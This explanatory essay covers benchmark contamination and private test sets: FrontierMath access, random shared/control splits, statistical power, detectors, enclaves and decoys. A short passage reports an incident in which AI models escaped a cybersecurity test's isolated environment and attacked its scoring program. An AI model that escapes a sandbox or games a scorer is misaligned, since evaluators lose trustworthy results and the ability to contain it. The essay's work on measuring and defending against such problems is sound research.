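On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result gave no evidence of overfitting, but the result isn't good evidence against overfitting either. If the two groups of problems were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The more natural explanation is that the 20 withheld problems are easier. The three models' results don't independently confirm this, because the models attempted the same problems and often solved the same ones.

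Easier withheld problems could hide an advantage from access. For example, a model from a company with no access might score 20% on the shared problems and 60% on the withheld ones. An OpenAI model that scored 30% and 60% would have a 10-point advantage from access but still do much better on the withheld problems. Scoring other companies' models on both groups would show the difference in difficulty, but Epoch AI's announcements of these results give the breakdown only for OpenAI's models.

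In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI reports that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap is statistically significant, and 53 problems are enough to detect only a large effect. Even a significant gap would be weak evidence about the effect of seeing questions without answers, because OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems. Any gain from the statements alone could raise both scores and leave the difference unchanged, so the comparison can detect only a further gain from having the solutions.

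The Tier 4 comparison is between problems OpenAI has in full and problems it doesn't have at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing questions alone either. Measuring that effect would require comparing the 53 problems for which OpenAI has only the statements with equally difficult problems it never received. The 20 Tier 4 problems are unsuitable because they come from a harder tier.

### The 2026 revision

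After the June 2026 revision, which corrected or removed 42% of the problems, FrontierMath has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, of which twelve in total are public. Epoch AI still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details. Epoch doesn't break down the 338 problems by what OpenAI has access to.

The corrections provide a weak check on memorization. A model that had memorized a wrong answer from the old key would have scored a point in the first version and lost it in the second. Stewart reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, so no leading model seems to have depended heavily on the old errors. The check is less sensitive because some corrections changed a problem's wording but not its answer.

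In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the statement of one public problem didn't ask what its author intended. Several models had been giving 281718171540, the correct answer to the question as written. A model that had memorized the intended answer would have given that one instead.

Models didn't need access to the problems to score high. When the second version came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, although only OpenAI had access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 97.6% for that model on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The revision removed seven private Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the original 20 fully withheld ones remain. GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of these and so solved at least 92% of them, which means its score can't have depended mainly on the problems that OpenAI had with solutions.

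### Testing on the developer's servers

But by then, OpenAI's servers had received the 20 withheld problems more than once. Epoch AI had tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website. It had earlier tested GPT-5 Pro the same way, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy through the Google and xAI websites. An evaluator with a contractual right to keep problems private still has to show them to the model being tested.

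The models in the October 2025 comparison could also search the web. Epoch AI allows this because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. But a search query may contain part of a problem, which the search service would then receive too.

In Epoch AI's standard set-up for these tests, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and Epoch AI's software scores the answer. The developer's logs could contain the question and the model's attempt, but they wouldn't include the correct answer.

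A developer whose model is tested repeatedly could keep the model's responses as well as the questions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark. If OpenAI had kept the responses, it could have labeled each problem with GPT-5's most common answer without running the model again. Many of those labels would have been wrong, since the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once in those runs appeared to level off below 50%.

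In some cases, a developer could easily find the questions in a large log. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its standard instructions, in which only the problem and the type of answer change. The developer could search its stored traffic for that wording. Nothing in Epoch AI's accounts suggests that any developer has done so.

When a developer first receives a private test's questions during testing, it has already finished training the model being tested, so the questions can't affect that model unless the service updates it while it answers. The developer could still train later models on the questions, and this risk grows each time an evaluator reuses them.

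Data-retention terms determine whether the developer still has the questions when it trains those later models. A promise not to train on customers' data still allows the developer to store it, so employees might read the questions or use them to choose other training data. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the developer doesn't store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI offers this for GPT-6 Astra to eligible API customers. If the developer follows such terms, they would prevent it from training on the questions, using majority votes or working out the answers. An evaluator usually can't verify that the developer follows them.

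Models with downloadable parameters offer another solution, because the evaluator doesn't need to use the developer's servers. For data security, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks, after checking on public benchmarks that the model did equally well there. Fireworks often returned errors, so Epoch AI scored the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the result less precise. An evaluator with enough hardware could run such a model itself, without sending the questions to anyone.

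### Problems without a known answer

Epoch AI's benchmarks of unsolved problems start without an answer key. One of them uses special programs to check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI offers these programs for a fee on its *FrontierMath* page. A developer could use such a program to reward correct answers in training. Unlike in its arrangement with OpenAI for the original problems, Epoch AI commits to offering uniform, non-exclusive access. It charges partly because the problems take a lot of work to create and each solution effectively removes one from the benchmark.

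## Measuring and limiting the effect

FrontierMath's shared and withheld problems differ in difficulty, so the gap between them reveals little about the effect of access. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deciding at random which questions to share:

1. Write one pool of questions and finish checking them.
2. Assign each question at random to a shared set or a control set.
3. Send the developer the shared questions without their answers, and keep the control questions private.
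4. Test the developer's next model on both sets with the same settings, along with models from developers who received neither set.

Related questions, such as variants of one problem, should go into the same set. Otherwise, practice on a shared question could also raise the score on a related question in the control set, making the measured gain too small.

### What a random split can find

A model without access should score the same on both sets, apart from chance. For a model with access, the gap between the two scores estimates the test-specific gain but does not include the adaptation gain. In the earlier invented example, the gap would be 0.2 of the 4.2 points. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) classifies training on another random split of the same benchmark as "domain-level contamination". By that definition, training on the shared set also contaminates the control set.

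Finding the adaptation gain requires scoring the control set on a second copy of the model that has never trained on the shared questions. Usually only the developer can train that copy. An outsider could instead use a test of the same ability written by different people in a different format. If the developer's model leads its rivals by 4 points on the control set but not on the other test, it may have adapted to the benchmark's style, or it may just have different strengths.

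Several benchmarks publish one part and hide another. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a released part, a hidden part for its leaderboard, and 672 reserve questions in case the hidden part leaks. The benchmark's designers conclude that a new model has seen the released part if it scores far higher there than on the hidden part. *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several cognitive skills, compared ability estimates from its public and private parts for 47 model configurations. The estimates were nearly equal and had a correlation of about 0.97, so none of the models seems to have gained much on the public part alone.

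*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public tasks. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. Since almost every model did better on the public tasks, those tasks are probably a little easier. The OpenAI models' extra 3 to 5 points could be due to chance. Their similar gaps are only weak evidence against that, because related models tend to fail the same tasks. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a signal for auditors, not proof of contamination. The public half also includes reference answers, so even a clear gap wouldn't show the effect of seeing the questions alone.

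### How many questions it takes

If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of the difference between its scores on *n*₁ shared and *n*₂ control questions is

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂]

With *p* = 50%, 50 shared questions and 240 control questions, the standard error is √(0.0050 + 0.0010) = 0.078, or 7.8 points. At the usual 5% level, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 15 points, to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of finding a significant gap, the true gain must be 2.8 standard errors, or about 22 points. Adding control questions hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the 50 shared ones. Even an unlimited control set would only lower the required gain from 22 points to 20.

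Few plausible gains are that large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a model on three copies of six complete benchmarks, with answers. That model scored an average of 10.8 points higher than one trained on a similar number of clean examples. A split with 50 shared and 240 control questions would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a 10.8-point gain.

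The evaluator can reduce the error by having the model answer each question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance due to differences in difficulty between questions from the variance among a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over *K* attempts divides the answer variance by *K* but leaves the question variance unchanged. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6, so even unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of the total.

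A reference model that hasn't seen the shared questions can reduce the error caused by differences in difficulty between the shared and unshared sets. The evaluator subtracts the reference model's score on each question from the tested model's score, then compares the average difference on the two sets. If the shared questions are easier, both models should score higher on them, so the subtraction removes most of the effect.

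The table uses Miller's spread of difficulty and assumes that the two models' chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.9. "Detectable gain" is the true gain that gives an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Shared / control questions | Attempts per question | Reference model | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 240 | 1 | No | 7.8 | 21.8 |
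| 145 / 145 | 1 | No | 5.9 | 16.5 |
| 50 / 240 | 10 | No | 4.9 | 13.8 |
| 50 / 240 | 10 | Yes | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| 145 / 145 | 10 | Yes | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 10 | Yes | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The reference model has to resemble the tested one. With ten attempts per question, subtracting its score reduces the error only if the correlation is above 0.6. At 0.5, the standard error in the fourth row would be 5.3 points, which is worse than using no reference model. Real models are often similar enough for pairing to help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Pairing their results by question and averaging over repeated answers cut the standard error of the difference between two models from 6 points to 1 or 2.

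An evaluator could detect a smaller gain with the same pool of questions by giving one half to one developer and the other half to another. Each half is then exposed for one model and a control for the other. Averaging the two models' gaps halves the smallest detectable gain in the fifth row to 3.7 points. The result is the average of the two developers' gains, so it could hide a difference between them.

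No realistic test could detect a gain of 0.2 points. With one attempt per question and no reference model, detecting it would take nearly a million questions in each set. An evaluator can only put an upper limit on the gain, so reporting the confidence interval is more useful than reporting whether the gain is significant. For example, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap that Epoch AI found on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

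Testing many models creates false alarms. If an evaluator checks 20 models at the 5% level and none has gained, on average one will still show a significant gap. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for the number of comparisons and calculates how many questions a test needs. The simple formula for the standard error also gives too small a result when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave.

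### Repeating the test and the training

Scores on small mathematics tests vary a lot from run to run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points, most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 questions. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points, and changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15. A random split helps here because both sets are run with the same hardware and settings.

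Averaging more runs of one trained model does not remove the luck in its training. Dubey demonstrated this with the largest classification experiments, which had found no test-specific gain. In each of 500 repetitions, Dubey kept only one of the 20 samples per task, chosen at random, as if the experiment had been run only once. For BERT and GPT-2, with 100 labeled texts, 47% of the repetitions gave an effect of at least 0.04 in log-odds, which is about 1 point at 50% accuracy. The effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the statistical model treated every one as real. For Mistral 7B, half of the repetitions gave an effect of at least 0.08, about 2 points.

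Those false effects would matter on a leaderboard. A log-odds effect of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while neighboring entries on RAFT's leaderboard differ on average by a factor of 1.03. The results depended partly on which few texts the model trained on and on random choices during training. Too few test questions can't have been the main problem, because the analysis averaged over 25 tasks with 500 test texts each.

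The number of repetitions an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Testing a particular finished model on many questions is enough to find out whether that model does better on shared questions. To find out whether training on questions generally raises scores, a researcher has to repeat the training with different samples and seeds.

### What contamination detectors can establish

A contamination detector looks for signs that a model has trained on a test. Dubey tried one on two copies of Mistral 7B with a news classification task. The detector checks whether a model gives a data set a higher probability in its published order than in shuffled orders. The p-value was 0.33 for the copy trained on fresh texts, which is no evidence of contamination, and 0.015 for the copy trained on the unlabeled test texts, which would normally count as contamination. The detector correctly identified the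 exposure, but training on the test texts had not measurably raised accuracy compared with training on fresh ones.

A detector can also miss exposure that raises scores. If a developer uses the questions only to choose other training data, the model never trains on their text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, in its main results for base models, counts a test item as leaked only if the model reproduces both the question and the reference answer, so a model that had memorized only the questions would score 0% on this measure.

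Methods for detecting exposure are also often wrong. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models and found them correct in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One method, CoDeC, checks whether a model becomes less confident about an example after being shown others from the same data set. In a test with 2,000 documents per data set, CoDeC flagged every set, including those the models had not trained on.

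*LLM Dataset Inference* did best in that test, with correct results in 28 of 32 cases. It combines weak signs of memorization from many texts and compares the suspect set with texts the model has never seen. If the two sets differ in style or difficulty, the method can falsely indicate training. A random split supplies the comparison set this method needs. But Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 texts from each set to fit the method and at least 1,000 more for the final comparison, far more than a benchmark like FrontierMath has. The method also needs the probabilities a model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

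*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes watermarking a benchmark's questions before release so that an evaluator can later test whether a model was trained on them. This could give stronger evidence that the model saw the questions, but not that seeing them raised its score. A random split measures the gain however the developer used the questions, so the two methods complement each other.

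### Keeping questions secret until the test

An evaluator can also hold back the questions until the developers' models are final. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional exam that works this way. Developers know the rules and the general syllabus, and they submit their final models before the problems are revealed. One organizer runs all the models in the same way, then publishes the problems. The drawback is that every exam needs a new set of problems.

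For its SEAL leaderboards, Scale AI follows a rule that takes less work. A model counts only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. Scale AI makes exceptions for some major launches, but shows those models in gray with a note about the risk of overfitting. The rule prevents a developer from benefiting from prompts in its logs, but it also prevents the leaderboard from tracking a developer's progress on fixed questions.

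When test questions are kept private, outsiders have to trust the evaluator. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that outside researchers can't reproduce results on private questions. It cites FACTS Grounding, which publishes half of its test set, as a compromise. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of a conflict of interest, because some companies that run private leaderboards, including Scale AI, also supply training data to developers.

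A trial in 2026 addressed the problem of questions reaching the developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They used a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that even the computer's operator can't read. It works as follows:

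1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check that fingerprint against the software they have agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the evaluator the overall results and shuts down.

Neither side sees the other's material, and the encryption adds less than 5% in computing overhead. The 2026 trial protected a company's model and another organization's questions, whereas an earlier trial in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) used GPT-2 and a public data set, neither of which was secret.

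The evaluator still has to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider won't work together to extract the secrets, and that the approved software has no flaws. In this trial, Google was both the model's owner and the cloud provider, so the protection of the questions depended heavily on the chip manufacturers. The trial also used a small model, Flash Lite, so it doesn't show how easily the method would work for leading models that run on many chips. For a random split, the evaluator would want results for each question, or would have to run the paired comparison inside the enclave.

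*TRUCE* (2024) describes a simpler alternative, in which a third party trusted by both sides receives the model and the questions and runs the test without encryption. This needs no special hardware, but the developer has to let a copy of its model leave the company.

Withholding answers from the developer does not help if an AI agent can find them during the test, either on the web or in the test's own files. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the attack was aimed at the scoring program.

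### Fresh questions and decoys

Writing new questions for each round of testing makes it useless to memorize the old ones, but the work required depends on the kind of question. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a benchmark that automatically makes new questions from the last six months of research papers. The model has to put pieces of text in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next. These questions take little work to make, but they cover a narrow set of skills, and anyone who finds the source paper has the answers. FrontierMath took far more work. Mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, and Epoch AI still had to correct or remove 42% of them.

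Replacing the questions removes the test-specific gain from earlier rounds but leaves the adaptation gain. If this year's questions resemble last year's, a model trained on last year's will do better on both. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes to a contaminated score and argue that a private test set blocks only one, the leak of the questions themselves. The others include training on the sources the evaluator used to write the questions and training on the same pattern of question. Changing the format each year would reduce the adaptation gain but make scores from different years hard to compare.

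An evaluator can remove questions from a public benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI says it can drop FrontierMath Erdős problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This requires no new questions, but the set shrinks as people and models solve more problems.

An evaluator who has to hand over questions could mix them with decoys, questions that look real but don't count towards the score. Suppose 50 real questions come with 450 decoys. Having experts answer all 500, at the earlier example's average of $1,440 per question, would cost $720,000 instead of $72,000. Having a strong model answer them, at $50 to $100 per question, would cost only $25,000 to $50,000. Decoys therefore offer good protection only while models can't answer the questions reliably.

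Decoys that resemble the real questions may also increase the adaptation gain, because they give the developer 450 more relevant practice questions. Decoys that don't resemble them are easy to filter out. The evaluator can also score the decoys privately. If the evaluator chose the 50 real questions at random, any gain should be about the same on the decoys. Including them therefore doesn't make the score more accurate, but it does allow a more precise comparison with a control set that the developer never received.

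*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends detecting cheating by hiding random values, called canaries, in places an honest solver has no reason to look. A model that reproduces a canary has reached material it was not supposed to see. A canary in an exposed question can show that a model trained on that question, but not that the training raised the model's score.

### Limited scores, encryption and contracts

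Coarse scores, such as those from the Ladder, and limits on submissions protect only against learning answers from the scoring server, and they make it harder to measure the gain from seeing the questions. If a public leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest 5 points, outsiders can't measure a 2-point gap between shared and control questions. The evaluator still can if it keeps the exact scores.

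*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu et al., 2023) recommends publishing a test in an encrypted archive, with the password beside it and a license that forbids sharing altered copies. This takes evaluators almost no effort. A person can open the file in seconds, but a program that collects web text for training will usually pick up only scrambled data. Encryption therefore keeps the questions and answers from entering training data by accident. It is not meant to stop anyone who wants to use them, and an AI agent with web access could open the archive as easily as a person.

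Jacovi and colleagues also advise evaluators not to test models through services that may train on what users send. Their proposals assume that developers want clean tests and will cooperate. A promise not to train on the questions is useful if they do, but it should also rule out using the questions to choose other training data or select between model versions, and paying people to write similar questions. Otherwise, a developer could keep the promise and still get much of the adaptation gain.

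Jacovi and colleagues consider leaderboards with withheld answers only a partial solution, because the questions can still end up in training data and a developer's staff may label them without knowing that they belong to a benchmark. Some developers also don't use these leaderboards. For five chosen at random, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard whose developers cited the data set but reported scores on the public development set and never submitted results.

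### Recording who had the questions

Disclosing which questions a developer has seen doesn't prevent any gain in its scores, but outsiders need that information to analyze shared and control questions separately. A useful record would list, for each set of questions, which developers have the text, which have the answers, when they received them and what the contract allows them to do. It should also include every test run on a developer's servers. Epoch AI could publish separate scores for FrontierMath because it had kept track of who had what.

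Current reports rarely contain enough detail. Angulo and colleagues propose a form to accompany each score that records results on different groups of questions, the computing effort allowed, the precautions against contamination, and whether the evaluator tested the model on regenerated questions. "Unknown" is a valid entry, because outsiders often can't tell what a model trained on. Angulo and colleagues also had two people check 41 documents, about half from organizations that release models or benchmarks and the rest research papers. Only 13% reported the computing effort, and none addressed all five routes to contamination.

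The two people often disagreed about which parts of the form applied to a document. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are uncertain and the form needs clearer instructions. The form also has no separate item for questions without answers. A developer that had only the questions could truthfully report that it never had the answer key, without revealing that it could have trained on the test questions.
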